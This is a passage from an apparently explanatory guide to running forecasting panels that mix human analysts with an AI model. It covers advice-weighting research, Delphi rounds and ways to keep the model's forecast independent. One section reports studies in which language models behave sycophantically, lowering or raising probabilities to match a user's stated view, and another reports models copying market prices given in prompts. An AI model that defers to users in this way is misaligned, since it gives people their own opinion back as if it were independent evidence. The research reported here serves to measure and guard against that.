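The evidence for asking for the range before the best guess is weaker. Later experiments with members of the public asked half of them for the best guess first. This had no significant effect on how often the ranges contained the truth, and asking for the range first made best guesses only slightly more accurate. The benefit of the format therefore seems to come mainly from letting people state their own confidence.

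Experts in Uncertainty, a network of elicitation researchers, gives a shorter version for yes/no events that asks for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate. Two analysts may both give a best estimate of 55%, one with a range of 50% to 60% and the other with 20% to 85%. The facilitator should expect the model's forecast to move the second analyst more, and has reason to worry if the opposite happens.

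### Measuring how far people follow advice

Once the facilitator has an estimate from before the advice and one from after it, the influence of the advice is easy to measure. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the revised estimate covers:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst starts at 40%, sees the model's 75% and moves to 54%. The weight is (54 − 40) ÷ (75 − 40) = 0.40. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unreliable when the two are close. For example, an analyst who moves from 74% to 76% after seeing 75% gets a weight of 2.

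A high weight on the model's estimate does not necessarily mean that the analyst is deferring to the model. If the analyst and the model are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.5 gives the smallest expected error. If the model is much more accurate, the best weight is closer to 1.

The measure comes from the judge-adviser experiment, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. A "judge" makes an estimate, receives someone else's and then gives a final answer. The most consistent finding is that judges give other people's advice too little weight relative to their own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also observes this in its data. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

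Researchers have also tested what happens when an algorithm replaces the human adviser. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, and called this algorithm appreciation. The findings are compatible because seeing an algorithm fail is different from hearing that advice comes from one. Both studies predate chatbots, and neither describes a general attitude that a facilitator could count on today.

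More recent work suggests that the label alone matters little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* plots data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people changed their minds to a similar extent whether the researchers labelled the advice as human or AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly. A donation has no correct answer, so the study shows only that people's reported trust in an adviser can be a poor guide to the adviser's influence. A facilitator who wants to know whether members defer to the model should measure their deference rather than ask them about it.

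### An advice experiment from 2026

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured these weights in a forecasting game. Sixty-nine people, taking part for a university course, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. In each round they read a task card, made a forecast, saw advice and made a final forecast. The advice was labeled as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it in advance.

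Each label appeared alone in two rounds. The table shows the results by two methods:

| Source of the advice | Fitted weight, all rounds pooled (95% interval) | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI has the highest fitted weight, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the individual averages reverse the order of the sources. The two methods give different results because the fitted weight depends mostly on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose one person is 10 units from the advice and doesn't move, while another is 100 units away and moves 60. Their average weight is 0.30, but the fitted weight is 0.59. Participants in this game apparently moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was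 far from their own forecast. A panel that reports a weight of advice should therefore say how it calculated the weight.

In the experiment, people used all three sources a good deal without abandoning their own forecasts. When both AI sources appeared together, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI. An analyst who consults a private chatbot as well as the panel's model may therefore end up with a forecast based about two-thirds on AI. The experiment can't show which source people trust more, because each label came with different tasks and everyone saw them in the same order.

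Professionals can lean on AI about as much. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51 and anchored on it more strongly under time pressure. A facilitator should therefore not reveal the model's forecast only an hour before the final estimates are due.

Another part of the game made participants type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 30% when it had ten, with the same time limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. A small inconvenience can evidently keep many people from consulting a model, so a facilitator who wants them to think first could use one.

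### The Berkeley pilot

Vivienne Ming's pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, looked at how people use a model when nobody tells them how. The main study had 78 participants (42 students and 36 other adults from the area) in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team got ten questions from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, with answers due between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members talked to one another but entered separate forecasts.

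Ming then grouped the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 25.

| Forecasters | Number | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 (14.4 to 15.0) |
| Models without people | 4 models | 5.5 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 (9.7 to 11.0) |
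| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 (20.6 to 42.7) |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 (3.5 to 4.1) |
| The market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used the model to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming's notes, they used it to support their reasoning instead of challenging it. A person who gives 70% to something that doesn't happen scores 49 on that question. If the model's agreement had raised their estimate to 90%, they would score 81, which is worse. The people who reasoned back and forth with the model asked what could intervene or what the market might be missing, and left the data to the model. They also scored higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking.

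The pilot doesn't show that guessing first caused the bad forecasts, though it may seem to count against the estimate-first rule, which asks everyone to make a guess before seeing the model's. Nobody assigned the styles, and people who look for confirmation may forecast badly with or without a model. The study reports no estimates from before people used the model, so we can't tell whether the nine got worse or were poor forecasters from the start. The people who reasoned back and forth may well have started with guesses too.

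There are other reasons for caution. The two most striking groups had nine people each, so a few individuals could account for the results. Ming defined the styles after the fact, and the paper doesn't say whether whoever sorted the participants knew their scores. It also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is mathematically impossible and suggests an error in the data. The market's score of 3.5 indicates that most of the questions were fairly easy.

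The average score for all 42 people with AI doesn't depend on the sorting. It is about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 of people without AI and far worse than the models' 5.5, so simply having access to a model gave people little of its accuracy.

In a side study, another 30 people used a weak open model that Ming had retrained to withhold answers and prompt them to reason. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, and they scored 4.2. Nine of 42 had done so in the main study, a difference in proportion that could easily be due to chance. Those who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding the answer prevented copying, but it also removed the benefit of the model for most people in this study.

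### Does recording a guess harden it?

People may defend a number once they have committed to it. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group made an estimate, saw five other people's and gave a final answer. The other group saw six people's estimates and gave an answer without being told which food the estimates were for. The second group was more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76 for the first. Members of the first group had stuck to their initial estimate in more than half of cases.

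In a second experiment, the informed group knew the food but did not record an estimate before seeing the advice. The average errors were again 66 and 76. Knowing the question was therefore enough for people to form an opinion and favour it over the advice, even without writing a number down. A panel can't avoid this by skipping the first estimate, because its experts always know the question.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders a panel can choose between: seeing advice before forming an opinion, or after. Across five studies, people who saw the advice first tended to adjust away from it, and they were less likely to end up close to it than people who had decided first. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that people who decided first were more accurate and less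 influenced by bad advice. Both orders were better than no advice.

Several experiments have randomised whether people answer before or after seeing an AI's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who predicted before seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate, though the gain was small. A similar experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found no difference. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first were less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers about the ingredients of meals. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants' guilt with the help of a fictitious AI. The AI's wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before making their own judgement.

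Tests with wrong advice can measure only the benefit of resisting it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) also measured what people lose by resisting good advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's was different. Those who saw the findings from the start did only marginally better overall, because they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening conditions, which the radiologists presumably checked for most carefully themselves.

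The largest test with professionals and a language model found no clear overall difference between using the model first and using it second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a version of GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who used it first scored 85% and those who used it second scored 82%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of using it second to 7.6 points in favour of using it first. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

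Answering first partly protects people from a model's mistakes, but it can also make them too slow to accept a good correction. None of these experiments tested experts forecasting world events with a current model, so we don't know how large either effect would be on a real panel. If the model is much more accurate than the panel members, their final answers may well be better when they see its forecast first.

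Unlike a doctor with a patient, a panel can keep the first estimate, the model's forecast and the revised estimate as separate numbers. If members cling to their first guesses, only the revisions are affected, and the facilitator can instead combine the first estimates with the model's forecast by a fixed rule. In the calorie experiment, a plain average of the six available estimates had an error of 55, compared with 76 for the people who weighed the same six numbers themselves. If members see the model's forecast first, the facilitator gets only one number from each of them and can't separate the member's judgment from the model's. That is a good reason to collect estimates first, even where it makes the revisions somewhat worse.

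Collecting people's estimates first can make the model's estimates less independent if people share theirs with it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought a question through are more likely to tell their adviser what they concluded, and so to influence the advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

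## Keeping the model's estimate independent of the people's

A panel also has to keep people's estimates from influencing the model's. A model can repeat a crowd forecast or market price that someone has shown it or that it finds while searching the web. It can also change its answer when a person objects.

The harm is easy to miss because the model's number still looks like a separate opinion. On the gasoline panel, the people's median is 55% and the model's own forecast is 75%, so a rule that weights the two equally gives 65%. Suppose the model sees the 55% first and moves halfway towards it, to 65%. The same rule now gives 60%. The people's median now has three-quarters of the weight, although the organisation thinks it has half. If the model copied the median, the panel would report 55% as the joint view of people and AI.

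### Copying a number in the prompt

ForecastBench gives the models in its tournament a recent market price for each market question. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in 2025 GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. This put it ahead of all other models on market questions, including several newer ones. The prices were about ten days old by the deadline, so it would have done even better by copying the current ones.

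Seeing a human forecast can make a model more accurate. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, used a three-month tournament in which 925 people forecast 31 yes/no questions. When the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise, the models' accuracy rose by 17 to 28 per cent. But averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise.

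Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gain is now only of historical interest, but the comparison with averaging still matters to a panel. A plain average gives the human median the same weight on every question, while a model that revises its own forecast in effect gives it a new weight each time, and these two models weighted it poorly. The people in the calorie experiment also did poorly when they weighted other people's estimates themselves.

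### The price-copying analysis of August 2026

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price and found that 442 scored significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price, but their advantage is significant only without a correction for running 527 tests (p-values of 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

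The test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The post describes it as the price that the forecasters were given, which would be a less strict standard. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A program that copied the price in its prompt would therefore do slightly worse than the newer price, and over enough questions it could end up among the 442.

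Dominus also gives a fairer comparison, on the benchmark's 100-point scale, where higher is better. Submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would score 70.93 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

The clearest evidence of what the price contributes comes from basic models that ForecastBench runs twice on the same questions:

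| Forecast | Typical score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price from the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 |

Nearly all of these models' accuracy came from the market price, and their adjustments to it typically made the forecast less accurate. However, they had no search tools, and nobody has published paired runs for systems like Cassi's. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, though as Dominus says, this doesn't show how the system arrived at its numbers. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

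When Dominus asked about the scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that tournament systems have tools, so the price on the due date is the appropriate standard for them. The institute has not replied on the forum page to the finished analysis, though Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the effects behind it. Bastani and colleagues had also pointed to a separate leaderboard for models without prices or tools, where accuracy on market questions was improving by 0.036 Brier points a year.

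That is good evidence that models are becoming better forecasters, but it doesn't show whether the systems at the top of the tournament forecast independently. Good Judgment complained in July that this question was "entirely unexplored", and the August analysis doesn't answer it. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard that excludes prices, which would make the question harder to answer.

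### A score close to the market's

Suppose a market gives two events probabilities of 80% and 40%, and only the first happens. The market's Brier score is 0.10. One model copies the market, so it also scores 0.10. Another model, which never saw the market's forecasts, gives 60% and 20% and scores 0.10 too. Averaging the first model's forecasts with the market's changes nothing, but averaging the second model's with the market's gives 70% and 30%, which improves the score to 0.09. A panel that can already see the market price therefore benefits only from the second model, even though both models have the same score.

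The useful test is whether adding the model's forecast improves a prediction based on the market price. Subtracting the market's score from each model's doesn't help. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* explains that the market's score on a question is the same for every model, so subtracting it shifts all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system this way. On questions from heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but the best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. A model can therefore be worth including on a panel even if it is less accurate than the market. On ForecastBench, where the system was more accurate than the market, adding the market price did not improve its forecasts.

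*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four AI systems with a simple baseline that copied the market price where there was one and used historical base rates elsewhere. Only Murphy's own system beat the baseline significantly overall, and its lead on the 200 market questions alone could have been due to chance. An organisation choosing a model could run the same comparison on its own past questions.

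### Finding forecasts through search

Leaving the market price out of the prompt isn't enough if the model can search the web. Bastani and colleagues warned that more capable models might look up prediction markets without being asked. In the Financial Times test on interest rates, Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which derives probabilities from futures prices, appeared as anchors in the AI system's written reasons.

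A facilitator could adapt the barrier that Murphy built to stop the system from finding the answers to past questions. The system can't open certain sites, including Polymarket, and a second model screens the search results and discards any with information from after the forecast date. When a third model checked one batch, it flagged only 21 of the 1,377 results that had passed the screen, but those 21 affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The screen had also discarded 577 harmless results. A screen for prices and published forecasts would probably have similar problems, and a single leaked price may be enough to anchor the model.

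The facilitator also has to decide what counts as a forecast. On the gasoline question, Polymarket's odds clearly do. Gasoline futures prices are a harder case, because they are a market's forecast of nearly the same thing, but few fuel analysts would want to work without them. A reasonable rule is to exclude forecasts of the question's outcome, allow related prices and record which prices the model used.

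### Giving way to an objection

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along too readily with what the user seems to believe or want. On a panel, an analyst might write "75% is far too high" without giving a reason, and the model might lower its estimate to 60%. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval, and people approve of answers that agree with them.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation overemphasises approval. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But a source that the researchers described as reliable had far more influence than the user. It made little difference whether the user or only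 a private grader would see the answer. The models seem to treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

If so, telling a model to resist the user may also make it less likely to accept good suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating. On the gasoline panel, a model given such an instruction might resist the refinery expert who talks too much but also ignore the analyst with the tanker data.

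Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that a model can be much less likely to change its answer after advice when it sees its own first answer. They asked models to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then showed them advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers hid the first answer in half of the conditions. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the small model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39% of the time with the first answer visible and 85% of the time with it hidden.

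The researchers compared these reactions with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in confidence that the adviser's accuracy justifies. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. If a model is 75% confident that gasoline will exceed $4.00 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 56%. A reaction 2.58 times as large would lower it to 27%.

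The table shows how far, on average, the model's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Contradicts the first answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident even when it had learned nothing new. When the model was contradicted, this overconfidence more than offset its overreaction, leaving it slightly overconfident but closer to the ideal than when its answer was hidden. A facilitator who sends a model counter-arguments might therefore do better to show it its first forecast as well. This inference is tentative because it rests on a small model and geography questions, though GPT-4o had the same two biases.

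Less research covers how sycophancy affects probabilities, the form that forecasts take. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) includes one forecasting task, in which models read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and predict how it will end. The researchers asked for each probability in three ways: with no opinion attached, with an unnamed person's prediction, and with the user's own prediction. If the user's prediction shifts the model's estimate more than the same prediction from someone else does, the extra shift is sycophancy rather than a response to the evidence.

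They also checked each answer against the model's other estimates. Suppose a model puts the chance of gasoline above $4.00 at 60%. It also estimates that the chance of seeing few tankers in March is 50% if the price will exceed $4.00 and 25% if it won't. Once it learns that there were few tankers, its own numbers imply a probability of

(0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 75%

If the model answers 85% because the user expects a price rise, its estimate is ten points too high. Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts across several models. These shifts mostly increased the error of models that already overreacted to evidence. When a model reacts too little, shifting toward the user's view can reduce its error by accident.

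Objections that come with arguments can also mislead a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had models judge scientific claims before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A panel's reasons may therefore make a model's forecast worse, so the forecast it made without them is worth keeping.

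### A sealed first run and a logged second run

A facilitator can guard against all this with four steps:

1. Run the model on the question alone, with no human forecasts, no market prices and no hint of what the panel thinks.
2. Repeat this sealed run several times in fresh conversations, and record the average and the spread.
3. Run the model again, the same number of times, with the panel's reasons, and log everything it receives.
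4. Require every revised forecast to name the evidence that caused the change.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a hybrid panel. Researchers have tested the first two steps on forecasting models, but the evidence for the last two is indirect.

Sealing a model off from the market price will often make it less accurate, as the paired runs on ForecastBench show. But Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the existing forecast roughly halved the value they could add to it. The facilitator can still include the market price in the final combination as a separate forecast, so that it counts only once.

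Hiding a price from the model is much better than telling the model to ignore it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. A warning about anchoring made no difference to accuracy, and an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.03. The basic prompt contained only the question, so the study did not directly test whether a model can disregard a price it has seen.

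**Repeated runs.** Murphy ran his system five times on each question and found that averaging more runs improved accuracy. The runs can differ widely. One question asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. The five forecasts averaged 57%, but their standard deviation was 20 points because different searches had turned up different evidence.

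The spread between runs determines how large a revision must be to distinguish it from noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of s × √(2/5). When s is 20 points, the standard error is about 13 points, so a ten-point change after the model reads the panel's reasons could easily be noise. When s is 3 points, the standard error is about 2 points, and the same change would be a real response.

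All the runs of a model may share a mistake, so a small spread between them doesn't mean that the forecast is accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, which limits the value of further forecasts from the same model or similar ones. Five runs of one model should therefore count as one panel member.

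The nearest evidence on the second run comes from groups of models without people. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), exchanging views made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of identical ones. Models also made more substantive revisions when each had different evidence. This suggests that the panel's reasons will help most when they contain information the model couldn't find, like the tanker data.

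The facilitator should send the model the panel members' reasons without their estimates, and attribute the reasons to an unnamed panel member. If an analyst pastes in a comment beginning "I think", the model may give it extra weight, as Shapira and colleagues found with users' claims. Describing the comment's writer as a leading expert could add even more weight, since sources that sounded reliable had more influence than users in their experiment.

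Murphy's system has to give a reason each time it changes its probability, as part of a running record of its estimate, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The full record improved the score by 3.0 points on the 100-point scale with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but it didn't help GPT-5.4. Murphy did not test the requirement to give reasons on its own.

On the gasoline panel, the facilitator would accept a move from 75% to 82% if the log gave the tanker data as the reason. A move to 65% because "most panel members are lower" would be conformity, and the facilitator would keep the 75%. But the rule shouldn't require new evidence. In the best of the five WorldAtlas runs, the model dropped its estimate from 65% to 28% at the last step without finding anything new. It had connected facts already in its notes, which suggested that the site used fixed map images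 that someone would have to redraw by hand.

A model can also give a plausible reason for a change that had another cause. The facilitator can check by removing the evidence the model cited and running the model again with everything else unchanged. If the forecast still moves from 75% to 82% without the tanker data, something else in the panel's comments caused the change.

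## Running anonymous rounds with feedback

Once the facilitator has a private estimate from every person and a sealed forecast from the model, the panel can exchange information in anonymous Delphi rounds.

### A round, step by step

The five analysts on the gasoline panel put the probability at 30%, 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%, and the model puts it at 75%. The facilitator runs each round in four steps:

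1. Remove the names, calculate the median (60%, with the model counted as one member) and the middle half of the estimates, and edit the reasons into one list.
2. Send each analyst this summary with a reminder of his or her own last answer. Give the model the reasons in a separate, logged run.
3. Collect new private estimates. Anyone far from the rest, here the analysts at 30% and 80%, explains why.
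4. Repeat, or stop and report the median of the last round.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical Delphi as continuing until the answers hardly change. Fixing the number of rounds in advance is safer, because answers can stop changing while they are still wrong. Two or three rounds are probably enough. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions converge mostly between the first and second rounds, and that in one of his four-round experiments the answers were most accurate in the second.

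### The RAND experiments and Campbell's forecasts

In RAND's 1968 experiments, Dalkey paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They worked in groups of 11 to 30 and could not look anything up. Between rounds they normally saw the median and the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the answers. Dalkey's report also covers the ten graduate students from the summer before, and a doctoral study in which Campbell asked graduate students, some with business experience, to forecast 16 economic indices.

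| Comparison | Questions where the first was more accurate | No difference | Questions where it was less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires against face-to-face discussion (10 people) | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Group median after feedback against before (23 people) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same 23 people after discussing in small groups, against before the discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Campbell: Delphi against the forecasters' usual methods | 13 | 1 | 2 |
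| Median after feedback against before, eleven groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Median after answering again with no feedback, two groups | 13 | 11 | 16 |

The small experiments are weak evidence on their own. If questionnaires and discussion were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 4 more than a third of the time.

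Campbell's 13 to 2 result looks much stronger, but economic indices tend to rise and fall together, so 16 of them count as fewer than 16 independent tests. His comparison group could also use any method it liked, so he showed that Delphi beat an unorganised effort, which is easier than beating a well-run meeting. Afterwards he had all the teams discuss four or five of the indices face to face and agree on an answer. The Delphi teams' answers got worse in seven cases out of nine, while the other teams' answers improved in six out of nine.

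The eleven groups provide the best evidence in the report. Of the medians that changed after feedback, 64% became more accurate, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. No group had more medians get worse than get better. But the typical improvement was small, and more than a third of the changes made the median less accurate.

In Dalkey's earlier experiment, people who just answered again did about as well as people who received feedback. But in 1968, the medians of the two groups without feedback got worse slightly more often than they got better. Dalkey writes that both groups then improved once they received feedback, but in his table only one did, with 9 medians better and 5 worse. In the other group, 6 medians got better and 6 got worse.

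### A tally of studies and an attack from inside RAND

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, tallied the results of the Delphi studies published by then. Delphi beat a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

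A count like this gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original idea, because researchers often failed to control how expert the panellists were or what feedback they got. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out the relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright suspect that a Delphi run to the ideal specification would do better than the laboratory versions. They may be right, but the count can't show whether it would.

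Delphi's harshest critic, Sackman (1974), worked at RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, he called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged governments and companies to drop it until experiments had validated it. He objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and loose definitions of an expert, and cited evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He saw the convergence of panelists' answers as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

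Sackman examined about 150 of several hundred studies. He admitted that he had not proved most of their results invalid, and he did not compare Delphi systematically with rival forecasting methods. His criticism also does not fully apply to Dalkey's experiments, which tested the procedure with non-experts on questions with known answers. Sackman was criticizing its use with experts on questions that nobody had linked to a checkable answer. A panel that writes clear resolution rules and scores its forecasts avoids the worst of the problems he described. His charge about group suggestion is harder to dismiss, and Dalkey's own data partly support it.

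### Who has to move

Convergence alone doesn't make a forecast better. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that a Delphi panel's forecast can improve only if the members further from the truth change their answers more than the members closer to it, and generally in the right direction.

Simple algebra shows why. Suppose each member moves some share w of the distance from his or her first estimate x to the group's mean m. This share is the weight of advice, with the group's mean as the advice. The mean then changes by

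change in the mean = −(1/n) × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)

If all members move the same fraction of the way to the mean, the mean doesn't change. It changes only when some members move a larger fraction than others, and then it shifts towards those who moved less. The table applies this to the five analysts, whose mean forecast starts at 54%. Each analyst who moves goes halfway to that mean. The price did exceed $4.00, so a higher forecast is better.

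| Who moves | New estimates (%) | New mean | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30, 40, 55, 65, 80 | 54.0% | 0.212 |
| Everyone | 42, 47, 54.5, 59.5, 67 | 54.0% | 0.212 |
| Everyone except the two highest | 42, 47, 54.5, 65, 80 | 57.7% | 0.179 |
| Everyone except the two lowest | 30, 40, 54.5, 59.5, 67 | 50.2% | 0.248 |

In the last row, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from 50 points to 37, so the panel looks more certain, but its forecast is further from the truth than it was before the feedback.

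The median is harder to shift. It is 54.5% in all three rows where people move, because it changes only slightly unless somebody crosses the middle of the group. Suppose the analyst at 65% notices that most colleagues are lower and drops to 45%, while the others keep their forecasts. The median falls from 55% to 45%, and its Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers had been more accurate, on average, than people who changed them. When those who changed their answers moved towards the group, the group's mean shifted towards the answers of those who had kept theirs, and so usually towards the truth. This explains part of the improvement, but Dalkey could not account for the rest.

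People changed their answers mainly because they were far from the median. The chance of a change rose almost linearly with that distance, until the answer was far outside the middle half of the group's answers. Distance from the true answer also made people move more, but Dalkey found this effect much weaker. Feedback therefore works when the people far from the median are also far from the truth. An analyst who is an outlier because he has tanker data nobody else has seen feels the same pull toward the median as one who has misread the question.

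When the first-round median was already very accurate, later changes tended to make it worse. Close agreement in the first round was a sign of accuracy, but the same degree of agreement after feedback went with larger errors, so a panel should publish the spread of its first-round estimates beside its final forecast.

### Pressure to agree without names

Anonymity hides which answers came from a senior colleague, but members can still see where the majority is. Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology and concluded that Delphi members still feel two pressures to conform. They want to fit in, and they assume that a majority must know something. These pressures can make the result less accurate when a minority is right.

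Bolger and Wright also warn that members may treat a colleague's stated confidence as a mark of status, even when it is a poor guide to knowledge. RAND's data support this. The correlation between self-rated confidence or competence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and selecting the members with the highest ratings never produced a better subgroup. However, the group's average rating on a question did indicate how accurate the median was likely to be. So it makes sense for a facilitator to collect confidence ratings and report the average to the client, without showing members the individual ratings.

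Bolger and colleagues later measured how people respond to a majority when they know only its answers and reasons. Thirty people recruited online answered ten short-term yes/no forecasting questions and explained their answers. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, read between 6 and 18 of the first group's answers and reasons, and could revise their own answers. Two-thirds of the answers each participant read disagreed with that participant's initial answer.

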